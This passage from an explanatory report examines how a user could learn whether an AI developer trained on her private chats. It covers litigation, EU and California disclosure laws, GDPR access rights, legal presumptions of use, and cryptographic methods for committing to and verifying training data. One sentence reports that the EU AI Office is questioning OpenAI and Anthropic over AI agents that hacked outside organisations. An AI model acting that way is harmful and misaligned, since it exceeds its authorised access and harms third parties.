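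| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | August 2024 | Download records | Split ruling after ten months, then a settlement |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | November 2024 | Lyrics in the chatbot's answers | GEMA mostly won after a year |
| *De La Torre v. LinkedIn* | January 2025 | Records shown privately to the plaintiff's lawyers | Plaintiff withdrew after nine days |

Both sides in the Times case asked Stein in September 2026 to decide central issues without a trial. He had not ruled as of 2 November, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

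In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. The Times reported spending $10.8 million on litigation over generative AI in 2024. OpenAI says it has spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery. The publishers want OpenAI to reimburse some of their costs, including the time they spent in the sandbox, but even if they succeed, they will have had to pay for years of work first. Keller could not do that, so her realistic choices would be a lawyer who works for a share of any award, or a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

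Winning access to the records does not make them public. The September 2026 briefs black out traffic figures, revenue comparisons and executives' remarks, and the publishers' lawyers and experts read the chats under tight restrictions. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the files contained anything of theirs, because the plaintiffs were looking for their own articles. In Keller's own case, the court might allow only her lawyers and experts to see the training files, and they could then tell her the result but not show her the evidence.

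### Claims that suit a private draft

All these cases except LinkedIn's concern copyright, which protects the way an author expresses something but not the underlying ideas, facts or methods. In 2025 Stein dismissed one publisher's claim over summaries of its articles for that reason. OpenAI also quotes a Supreme Court opinion under which every idea in a copyrighted work becomes free to use "at the moment of publication". That wording doesn't cover unpublished work, but copyright does not protect the ideas in a private draft either. If a model learned Keller's weighting trick and used it in different words, she would probably have no copyright claim over the new proof. She might still have a claim over the copy that OpenAI made for training, but OpenAI would argue that making it was fair use.

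Trade secret law protects the information itself, however it is worded. The plaintiff must show that the information was secret and had economic value because it was secret, that she took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it improperly. A claim based on a broken promise is simpler. If OpenAI had promised Keller that it would not train on her chats and then trained on them, she would need to prove the promise, the breach and her loss, but not that her idea was secret or original.

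| Claim | What it protects | Keller's main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Her wording | The model may have taken only the idea, and fair use may excuse the copying |
| Trade secret | The idea, while it is secret and valuable | She gave it to a company whose terms may have allowed training |
| Contract | The company's promise | A court may put a low value on her loss |

Account settings matter here too, because a mathematician who left training on would find it hard to argue that she had taken reasonable steps to protect a secret, or that the developer had broken its word. One who had opted out, or who worked in a business account, could argue both. Thom would have difficulty with a trade secret claim over the techniques in his disputed proof, because he and Kun had published them, but that difficulty would not apply to unpublished extensions. Buckmaster and Alpöge kept their August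 results private until 7 September, two days after OpenAI's model reached its proof. They would still have to show that their theorem has economic value, which is not obvious for pure mathematics, although it was close to a problem with a million-dollar prize.

Independent discovery is a complete defence to a trade secret claim, so OpenAI could try to use the prompts and the agents' 2.7 million messages to show that its model reached the forced construction by itself. Those records would show how the agents searched, but not whether earlier training had made that route more likely, so the pair would also have to ask for the training files. In California they would first have to describe their secret with reasonable particularity, which means explaining their method to OpenAI's lawyers.

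Contract claims also have practical limits, because consumer terms often cap damages and send disputes to private arbitration, where discovery is usually narrower and the result is not made public. To win more than a token sum in court, Keller would have to show that the training caused a loss, which is the hardest of the four accusations to prove.

Few suits have tested any of this on private chats. The LinkedIn case ended before a judge ruled on it. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action from September 2026 in which two ChatGPT users say OpenAI misled them about privacy. They allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. A judge would have to approve the class before the two could represent anyone else.

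Their complaint is about people reading chats, not about models learning from them. If the case reaches discovery, though, the plaintiffs could ask how OpenAI chooses chats for review, whether it can trace a reviewed chat to an account, and what it does with the contractors' summaries and ratings, including whether it trains models on them.

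## Laws that make the developer account for its data

Few people can afford years of litigation to find out what a company did with one draft. Legislators in Europe and the United States have tried cheaper ways to make developers account for their training data. Some laws require developers to publish a summary of that data. European privacy law lets people ask about their own data, and several bills would have courts presume that a developer used a work until the developer proves otherwise. Someone like Keller, the invented mathematician, would learn much more from some of these measures than from others.

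### What the summaries reveal

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has required a company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of the content it used for training. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before 2 August 2025.

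Companies have to follow the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They name large public datasets and describe private ones. They also list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, according to the Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). They give the amount of text only in broad bands, and the middle band runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would fall in that band, and so would its fine-tuning examples alone if they average 1,000 tokens each. Maynard compiled the filings into a dataset and concludes in *EU AI Act training transparency* that the form limits how much a reader can learn from any single summary.

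The form has an entry for users' data, where a company states whether it trained on people's exchanges with the model or with its other products, and describes those products in general terms. The company does not have to say how many chats it used or how it chose them.

Companies were slow to comply. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI and Google launched GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in 2025 with only brief descriptions of the training data, far short of what the form requires. Filings increased once the Commission could impose fines. AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026, and its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80. The tracker also lists 46 models that the group thinks should have a summary but don't, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6. AIAL grades each summary for transparency and usefulness.

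| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

AIAL, which graded the summaries, wants more disclosure, but the gaps it describes are easy to check. According to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no company had listed the websites it crawled, although the form asks for them. Most companies said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which edition. Anthropic wrote that "some data was collected up to" a certain date, which doesn't make clear when it collected the rest.

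California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It mainly requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets covering twelve topics, as quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). These include the data's sources, the approximate number of data points, whether the data contains personal information and when the developer collected it. Developers must also say when they first used the datasets, which could help someone check a developer's claim that it excluded certain data from training, but only for whole datasets.

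xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in December 2025 to block the law, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argued that California was compelling it to speak. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports that it called the decision "flawed from top to bottom". CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by a policy group that supports the law, says that OpenAI and Anthropic have been working to comply, and that it expects the appeals court's ruling later in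 2026.

xAI has a point that a detailed list of datasets could help its rivals. But a summary too general to tell Keller anything about her draft is unlikely to tell a competitor much about a training recipe.

Suppose a neutral observer thinks there is a 10% chance that OpenAI trained on Keller's draft, and OpenAI then states in a summary that it trained on users' chats. OpenAI would have to state this whether it had used her chat or only other people's, so the likelihood ratio is barely above 1 and the chance stays at about 10%. A statement that it had not trained on users' chats would be much more useful, because if it were true and covered every training stage, it would rule out her chat for that model.

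Neither law covered the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof when OpenAI announced the result. The AI Act's duty applies to models on the European market, and AB 2013's to systems that Californians can use, but OpenAI had not yet released that model. OpenAI has since published a summary for GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the result that Thom questioned. Thom can learn from the summary which categories of data OpenAI used, but not whether OpenAI used his conversations.

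In March 2026 the European Parliament called for much more detail, in the form of an itemised list of every copyrighted work a developer trains on (*Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, 2026). That might suit a newspaper or a record label, but a public list of unpublished drafts would expose the people who wrote them. Keller needs a way to ask privately about one text. The Commission encourages companies to answer individual questions from copyright owners, but this is voluntary and concerns works on particular websites.

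### Asking about one's own data

Thom works in Dresden, so he has a right that Buckmaster, in New York, generally lacks. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a company must tell people on request whether it is processing their personal data. If it is, it must give them a copy and tell them why it is using the data, who has received it and how long it expects to keep it. The company normally has a month to reply and can take two more if the request is complex.

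The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this right broadly. In 2023 it ruled that a patient could get a free copy of dental records even to prepare a claim against the dentist. It also ruled that Austria's postal service had to name the specific recipients of a person's data, unless it could not identify them or the request was plainly unfounded or excessive. In a case about a Finnish bank, it held that a customer could learn when and why staff had looked at his data, though usually not which employees. These rulings would help Thom with the accusation that a person at OpenAI read his work, because he could use them to ask whether a labelling contractor had received his chats, which company it was, and when and why anyone had read them.

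It is less clear how far the right extends to the mathematics in a chat. In 2017 the Court held that a trainee accountant's exam answers were his personal data, partly because they reflected his knowledge and way of thinking. In 2014 it had held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not the applicant's personal data. A mathematician's own messages look more like the exam answers, but a theorem that OpenAI had separated from its author and rewritten as a training exercise would be much harder to claim as personal data.

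A developer could also argue that its training copy is anonymous and that the GDPR no longer applies. The Court's September 2025 judgment in *EDPS v SRB* weakens this argument. An EU agency that deals with failing banks had collected comments from shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court accepted that coded data might not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify who wrote the comments. But as Constantin explains, the Court judged the agency's duty to inform people from the agency's point of view at the time of collection. By the same reasoning, a chat could be anonymous to a contractor and still be personal data for OpenAI.

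OpenAI's case would be stronger if it had destroyed the list linking training copies to accounts. But as long as Thom's original chats remain in his account, a text search could still match them to any copies that kept his wording. Deleting the chats would therefore weaken his claim.

Article 11 may also help Thom. It excuses a company from access requests if it can show that it cannot identify the person in its data, unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. A distinctive paragraph from an unpublished draft arguably does that, so Thom could send a few with his request and ask OpenAI to search the fine-tuning files, the reward-model data and the reviewed chats. OpenAI could still object that its files contain other people's data and trade secrets. In a 2025 case about credit scoring, the Court held that a company that objects on such grounds must show the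 disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

Article 5(2) also requires a company to demonstrate that it follows the GDPR's main principles. In 2023, after hackers stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court held that the agency had to prove its security measures were adequate. Thom would probably still have to prove that OpenAI had trained on his conversations, but if he did, the company would have to prove that the training was lawful.

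The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, applied these principles to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. It advised regulators to treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract that data, directly from the model or through prompts. Developers should support a claim of anonymity with documents and test results, including tests for membership inference and for whether the model repeats its training text. If a regulator finds the documents inadequate, it can conclude that the company has breached Article 5(2). Regulators can order a company that trained on data unlawfully to erase the dataset or even the model.

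Under the Board's test, someone like Thom may have no right of access to a model's weights. A model that trained on each of his chats once would probably never reproduce them, so the company might persuade a regulator that the finished model is anonymous. He would then have to ask about the training files instead. The Board's advice is also mainly about what developers should show regulators, not users.

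People have already used access requests to try to learn about training data. In 2023 the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained to Poland's regulator that OpenAI had left its training data out of its reply to him. In 2024 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint in Austria for a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. There is no public sign that either complaint has led a regulator to order a search of the training files. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, but Constantin reports that €9 million of that was for processing data without an adequate legal basis. The fine, which OpenAI contested, did not settle what an individual can see.

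### Presuming that the developer used the work

Several proposals would have a court presume that a developer used a work, so the accuser would not have to prove it. Under all of them, the developer could rebut the presumption with evidence.

In a non-binding resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a presumption that would apply when a developer has not fully met the disclosure duties Parliament wants, including the itemised list. A developer that lost would also pay the owner's reasonable legal costs. *‘AN IMPORTANT STEP’* (Currier, 2026) gives the vote as 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions. In its reply, the Commission promised to "explore the need for complementary mechanisms" to help copyright owners get information, but did not commit to a presumption.

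French senators have gone further and passed a bill. Under the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), a judge in a civil case would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if any clue from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The rule would also apply to cases already in court. The bill's title refers to cultural content, but its text covers any work protected by copyright, which would include the text of an unpublished proof. A dated chat from an account that allowed training, together with a closely matching passage in a published result, might well be enough to trigger the presumption.

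The Senate, France's upper house, passed the bill unanimously in April 2026, after the Conseil d'État, which advises the French state on legislation, gave its opinion in *Avis sur une proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'exploitation* (2026). According to the Senate, the Conseil found no conflict with the constitution or EU law but recommended some changes. The culture committee of the National Assembly, the lower house, approved the Senate's text in June, then adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026). The full Assembly was due to debate the bill the next day but ran out of time (Journal du Net, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026), so the bill still needs a vote there.

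The *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act*, a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2025, would let a copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on her work ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering it to hand over records. She would swear a declaration, and the clerk would issue the subpoena without a judge first deciding whether her suspicion was plausible. The developer would have to provide copies of her works that it had used, or records that identified them with certainty. She could not ask about anyone else's works or pass on what she received. If the developer failed to comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work.

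Senator Welch's office's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025) says the sponsors modelled the subpoena process on a procedure for internet piracy cases. The process would suit Keller because American copyright protects a draft as soon as its author writes it down, and she would not have to start a lawsuit first. But the bill does not explain how anyone would check a developer's answer that it found nothing. It is also unclear whether a developer that had kept no records would satisfy the subpoena by saying so or trigger the presumption.

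The TRAIN Act reached the House in January 2026, according to *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026). If Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The White House wants the courts to decide whether training on copyrighted works is fair use and has urged Congress not to interfere. The bill would not decide that question, because it concerns only whether a developer used a work.

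German courts already apply a weaker rule, the "secondary duty to state facts", which they developed from the Code of Civil Procedure. It applies when the claimant has no way to learn what happened and the opponent knows or can reasonably find out. If the claimant makes a plausible allegation, the opponent must explain in detail why it is wrong, not simply deny it. Otherwise, the judge treats the allegation as admitted.

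The Federal Court of Justice used this rule against Volkswagen in 2020, in a case over software that cheated emissions tests. The car's buyer could not know which executives had approved the software. Volkswagen did not explain in enough detail who had decided what, so the court accepted the buyer's allegation that senior management had known. The burden of persuasion stays with the claimant, who has to disprove the company's explanation if it is detailed enough.

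If Thom sued in a German court with enough evidence to make training on his chats plausible, Sellke's one-sentence denial, "that did not happen", would probably not be enough. OpenAI would have to explain what settings had applied to Thom's chats, which datasets it had checked and how. Thom would still need a legal claim, such as a breach of contract or of privacy law.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the developer must do | Status in early December 2026 |
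|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament's presumption | The developer has not fully met its disclosure duties | Prove it did not use the work | Non-binding request, no Commission proposal |
| French bill | A clue makes use of the work plausible | Prove it did not use the work | Passed the Senate, awaits a vote in the Assembly |
| TRAIN Act | The developer fails to comply with a subpoena | Prove it did not copy the work | Before Congress, not passed |
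| German duty to state facts | A plausible allegation about facts the developer knows | Explain in detail, or the judge treats the allegation as admitted | In force |

### Whether a presumption would be fair

According to the Sénat, the French bill is meant to correct the imbalance of information between developers and copyright owners and to encourage companies to negotiate licences. *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition* (2026), an editorial in a French law journal, argues that secret training data defeats the right to go to court, because nobody can sue over a use they cannot show. A presumption also gives companies a reason to keep clear records, which would make it easier to rebut.

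Developers object most strongly to having to prove that they did not use the material. Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece, calls this impossible and predicts a wave of lawsuits that would hurt French AI companies. That overstates the difficulty for a company that can search complete files, but it is closer to the truth for one that deleted its files or had a model rewrite the data.

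The objection is strongest for small companies that build on other people's models. The French text covers providers of AI systems as well as models, so it could apply to a start-up that adapts an open-weight model and has never seen the model's training data. A fair rule would let the start-up pass the claim on to the original developer, or presume only that the start-up had used the work in its own fine-tuning.

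False claims are another worry, and how many would succeed depends mostly on the developer's records. Suppose 1,000 people suspect a developer that trained on the work of 100 of them. Sixty of those 100 can produce a clue strong enough to trigger the presumption, and so can 90 of the other 900, so 90 of the 150 presumptions are wrong at first. If the developer can rebut 95% of the wrong ones, about five remain alongside the 60 correct ones. If its records are so poor that it can rebut only 20%, 72 remain, and more than half of the surviving presumptions are wrong. These figures are invented, but they show why lawmakers should pair a presumption with a duty to keep records.

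Companies also worry that they would have to reveal trade secrets to defend themselves. A sealed search by an independent expert would avoid most of that disclosure, but each search costs money, and a company facing thousands of claims would reasonably want a cheap standard procedure.

French industry groups also warn that some models could become unavailable in France, though *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (Boero, 2026) notes that they did not name any. *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (Satellifacts, 2026) reports that Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, has campaigned against the bill alongside the trade body Afnum. The warning may be partly a negotiating tactic, but a small developer might well decide that one country's customers were not worth the legal risk.

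*Amendement N°AC9* (Bothorel, 2026), a compromise proposed by one deputy, would have exempted companies from the presumption if they met the transparency duties in Article 53 of the AI Act. The committee rejected it. The exemption would have rewarded disclosure, but a company could have escaped the presumption by publishing a summary from which Keller could learn nothing about her draft.

Even a successful presumption would establish only that the developer had used Keller's draft, not that the use was unlawful or had contributed to the disputed proof.

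### What regulators have examined

A regulator can demand records that no individual could get. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models and request corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The AI Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation for the Office on how they obtained and selected their training data, in more detail than the public summaries.

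Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The Office also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel. An engineer who knew that a company had trained on chats from people who had opted out could report it through that channel. Such a report might be more useful to Keller than any summary.

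The Office's best-known inquiry concerns AI agents that hacked outside organisations, not training data. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Office is questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said its requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations of the incidents could begin in December.

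AIAL says the Office is also checking whether companies' training summaries comply with the law. These checks could improve the summaries without anyone inspecting the training files, and WilmerHale notes that the Commission does not plan to audit the content itself. The Commission can act on complaints, however, and a credible complaint about private chats would give it a reason to ask for the underlying records.

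The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead their customers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly asking for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Privacy policies contain the companies' promises about training, so the investigation could cover the question Buckmaster asked. But there is no public sign that the FTC or the AI Office has searched either company's training data for anyone's private material.

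In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that it accused of misleading people about facial recognition and of keeping users' photos after they closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos, along with the facial-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. If the FTC found that an AI developer had trained on chats from users who had opted out, it could seek a similar order. The order would punish the developer for breaking its promise, but a user would learn whether the developer had trained on her own draft only if the FTC also required it to search for the draft and tell her.

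## Records that outsiders could check

Courts and regulators usually ask for records after training is over, when the developer already knows which material is in dispute. A developer could instead prepare for a question from someone like Keller, the fictional mathematician, by creating in advance a record of its training data that it can't later alter and that outsiders can check without reading the data. Researchers have built most of the tools needed. The tools that take little computation leave gaps, and the mathematical proofs that could close those gaps are still far too slow for a large training run.

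### Fixing a dataset in place

Manifests often identify files by hash, a short code that changes if the contents change. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash, so a developer that publishes a dataset's hash cannot later pass off a different dataset as the same one.

Cryptographers call such a published code a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) requires it to be binding, meaning that nobody can open it to reveal different contents, and hiding, meaning that the code reveals nothing about the data. A plain hash is binding but not fully hiding, because anyone who guesses a short text can hash the guess and see whether it matches. The usual fix is to add a secret random number before hashing.

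A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, lets a developer prove that an item belongs to a dataset without handing over the whole dataset, as it would have to with a single code for everything. The developer hashes each item, joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one code remains, called the root. It publishes only the root. To prove that an item belongs to a dataset of a billion, it supplies the item and about 30 other codes, and anyone can then recompute the root and check that it matches the published one.

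Hashing takes little computing time. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would take up about 24 terabytes at four bytes each, which one processor core could hash in under seven hours at a gigabyte a second.

### Proving that a draft is absent

To prove that an item is missing, the developer sorts the codes before building the tree. Each code then has only one possible place, and the developer shows that the codes on either side of that place are next to each other. The security extensions of the internet's domain name system use the same idea to prove that a name does not exist.

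Suppose a dataset holds four chats whose hashes are 118, 342, 607 and 893. Real hash functions are far more complicated, but in this example the rule for joining two hashes is to multiply the left one by 7 and the right one by 3, add the results and keep the last three digits.

| Codes joined | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 118 and 342 | 7 × 118 + 3 × 342 = 1,852 | 852 |
| 607 and 893 | 7 × 607 + 3 × 893 = 6,928 | 928 |
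| 852 and 928 | 7 × 852 + 3 × 928 = 8,748 | 748 |

The developer publishes the root, 748, when it builds the dataset. Months later Keller hashes her draft and gets 451. The developer sends her the second and third codes, 342 and 607, and the codes they pair with, 118 and 893. She repeats the three calculations and gets 748, so these codes held those places when the developer published the root. The codes are in ascending order, so 451 would have to fall between the second and third. Those two are adjacent, so her code isn't in the list. In a dataset of a billion chats, she would see at most about 60 codes and none of the chats' text.

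The proof fails if the developer didn't sort the list. The developer could hide 451 at the far end of a large tree and still show Keller two neighbours with nothing between them. Either somebody has to check the order of the whole list once, or the developer can use a sparse Merkle tree, a variant in which each item's code determines its place. The developer then only has to show that the place for Keller's item is empty.

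Keller must also be able to link her text to a code, so the developer cannot add a secret number to each item. But if it uses plain hashes, a stranger could collect neighbouring codes and test guesses against them, such as a standard letter with somebody's name filled in. A verifiable random function solves this. It works like a hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. Keller would send the plain hash of her draft, and the developer would return the keyed code with a proof that it had calculated the code correctly.

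### What a list of codes leaves out

A commitment is useful only if the developer made it before the dispute. If OpenAI had published its first root on 10 September 2026, three days after Buckmaster's account, it could have built the tree that morning and left his drafts out. OpenAI would instead have had to publish a root for each dataset when it built the dataset, in a place it could not later alter, such as a newspaper or a public log. It would also have had to publish a root for any data it added during the search.

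Exact codes also miss edited copies. When a privacy filter replaces "Maria Keller" with "[name]", the chat gets a new code, so the developer could correctly prove that the old code is absent even if it trained on the edited chat. The developer could hash every run of eight words instead of whole chats. Most of these runs, like the newspapers' three-word sequences, would survive a light filter. Shorter runs survive more editing but match more ordinary prose. Hashing runs also requires nearly one code for every word, which is manageable for fine-tuning data. If another model had rewritten a proof, this method would not find it.

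The commitment would work better if the developer hashed the chats it had picked for training before the filter or another model changed them. Keller has the original wording in her exported chat, so her code would match even if the training file held only a rewritten version. The developer would have to publish its formatting rules, because even one extra space changes the code.

The largest gap, even with careful hashing, is that a dishonest developer could train on two datasets and publish the root of only one. The root fixes only what the developer listed. Ruling out such an omission requires connecting the list to the finished weights.

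### Replaying the training run

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) tried to make that connection for a different purpose, to let a developer prove that it had done the work of training a model and therefore owned it. The trainer logs its settings, regular checkpoints and the data used between them. A verifier picks some stretches of the log, reruns the training from the checkpoint at the start of each, and measures how close the result comes to the next checkpoint. The verifier has to allow for small differences, because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding.

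Attackers exploited that tolerance. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) describes one attack that invents checkpoints closer together than the tolerance, then adds noise to public images so that training on them barely changes the weights. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found that this attack fails when the verifier demands frequent checkpoints. It also described another attack that makes the training steps so tiny that the next checkpoint falls within the tolerance whatever data the log lists. Both attacks require the forger to know the tolerance in advance, and Suliman and colleagues point out that such tiny steps might look suspicious.

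In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud asked which data had produced the weights, the question Keller cares about. They call an answer a proof of training data. The developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints. They also assume a more determined cheat, who might spend more computing power on faking a transcript than on training.

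To stop the developer from fitting a different dataset to the same checkpoints afterwards, the method derives the random seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training items, ∘ joins the codes end to end, and r is a number the developer chooses so that it can run more than one experiment. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one letter of one chat changes both, and the old checkpoints no longer fit. Without such a rule, a developer could claim that the finished weights were its random starting point.

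The verifier then checks whether the model remembers the right things at the right time:

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the item

In experiments with GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Pythia models of up to a billion parameters, memorisation of a passage peaked at the checkpoint just after the model trained on it and then faded. Invented checkpoints lack this pattern. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any stretches of training the verifier reruns.

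The method is weakest at finding data that the developer left out of the transcript. A verifier cannot run the memorisation test on a passage they don't have. Rerunning a stretch of training exposed extra data even when Choi and colleagues had added only 5% from another source, but the verifier has to pick the right stretch. Their GPT-2 run had 18, so a verifier who reran three at random would have a one in six chance of including any particular one. A modest addition to a few stretches could escape. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot yet detect copyright violations, and a single chat is smaller than anything they tried to find.

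The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the developer cannot list that data in advance. The verifier needs to see the data and the weights, so Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated group of computers that both sides trust. The developer would hand over only hashes beforehand.

### Can a developer forge the record?

A developer that did train on Keller's draft might try to produce a training log that omits it. This is possible because the model learns from the average effect of a batch of items. If two items push a weight by 2 and 6, the average push is 4, and two other items that push it by 3 and 5 would give the same average.

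Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that this works on real models, at least approximately. They drew many batches without the unwanted item and kept the one whose update came closest to the original update. They concluded that even a complete log cannot formally prove that an item was absent, and that a developer can only prove that it followed a procedure designed for outside inspection.

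Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri showed in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) that when a statistical test correctly identifies an item as training data, a developer could defend itself with a forged log that leaves the item out. They produced such logs for at least 98.8% of the items in a collection of handwritten digits and 87.8% of those in a collection of small photographs. Forging did not work for items very unlike the rest of the data, which might help Keller if her draft is unusual enough.

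Others have disputed how serious the problem is. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions that a verifier can check on a saved checkpoint, and proves that if they hold, no other set of items could have produced the same update. The conditions held at every checkpoint sampled in the experiments. Baluta, in a talk of the same title, offered the test as a way for courts to settle artists' lawsuits over training data "beyond reasonable doubt". But the test concerns exact matches, and Suliman and colleagues argue that a verifier can insist on an exact match only if it has the original hardware and software.

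Suliman and colleagues measured the errors that forgeries produce. When a forger replaced a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times larger than ordinary rounding noise at two common levels of numerical precision, but only about 100 times larger in bfloat16, a less precise number format. In bfloat16, replacing one item in a batch of 100 sometimes left an error no larger than the noise. The tolerance is also hard to set. A verifier who allowed an error of 10⁻⁸, based on tests on its own machine, could reject an honest log from a different graphics processor, where the error reached 10⁻⁶. A looser limit would let more forgeries through.

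Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approached the question mathematically. They showed that the volume of possible data points that could replace a given item, within a tolerance ε, shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With d at 100 and r at 2, halving the tolerance divides this bound by 2⁴⁹, or more than 500 trillion. Random data would therefore almost never work as a forgery, and data that someone had engineered to work would probably look odd. The proof treats data as points in a continuous space, though, and text consists of separate words, so it is less reassuring about a chat than about a photograph.

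These results are least reassuring for a case like Keller's. The largest model Suliman and colleagues tested had fewer than six million parameters. Commercial developers train with large batches and often with low-precision numbers, and both make it easier to hide the replacement of one item. One chat among thousands in a batch may change the update so little that almost any other chat could replace it in the log.

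The best protection is to fix the batches before training starts. Choi and colleagues' method of deriving the seed from the data would do this, and *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses a verifiable random function to draw batches that the trainer cannot choose. It also makes the trainer prove how closely the effect of each item in a batch resembles that of the removed item, and flags items that could be used in a forgery. A developer that had already published its root and batch order could not replace Keller's draft after she complained, because it would have had to decide to hide the draft before the run began.

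### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For training, the statement would be that a certain procedure produced the committed final weights from committed starting weights, using only committed data. If the proof covered every step, the developer could not have trained those weights on an undeclared chat, and the verifier would not need to see the data or rerun the training.

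The developer first writes the training calculation as a very large set of equations. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the sumcheck protocol, a common way of checking such equations. Suppose the developer claims that about a million numbers add up to a certain total. In each round, the verifier sends a random number, and the developer must reduce its claim to a sum of half as many terms. After 20 rounds, only one value is left to check, and a developer that lied about the total would almost certainly fail. For calculations that don't reduce to adding and multiplying, the developer proves that each of its values appears in a public table of correct answers.

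*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes how a system called ZkAudit could apply this to a dispute. The developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for any calculation on the committed data, with a proof that the developer did it correctly. In Keller's case, the developer could prove that no passage in the data closely resembled hers, even after light editing, without showing her any chats.

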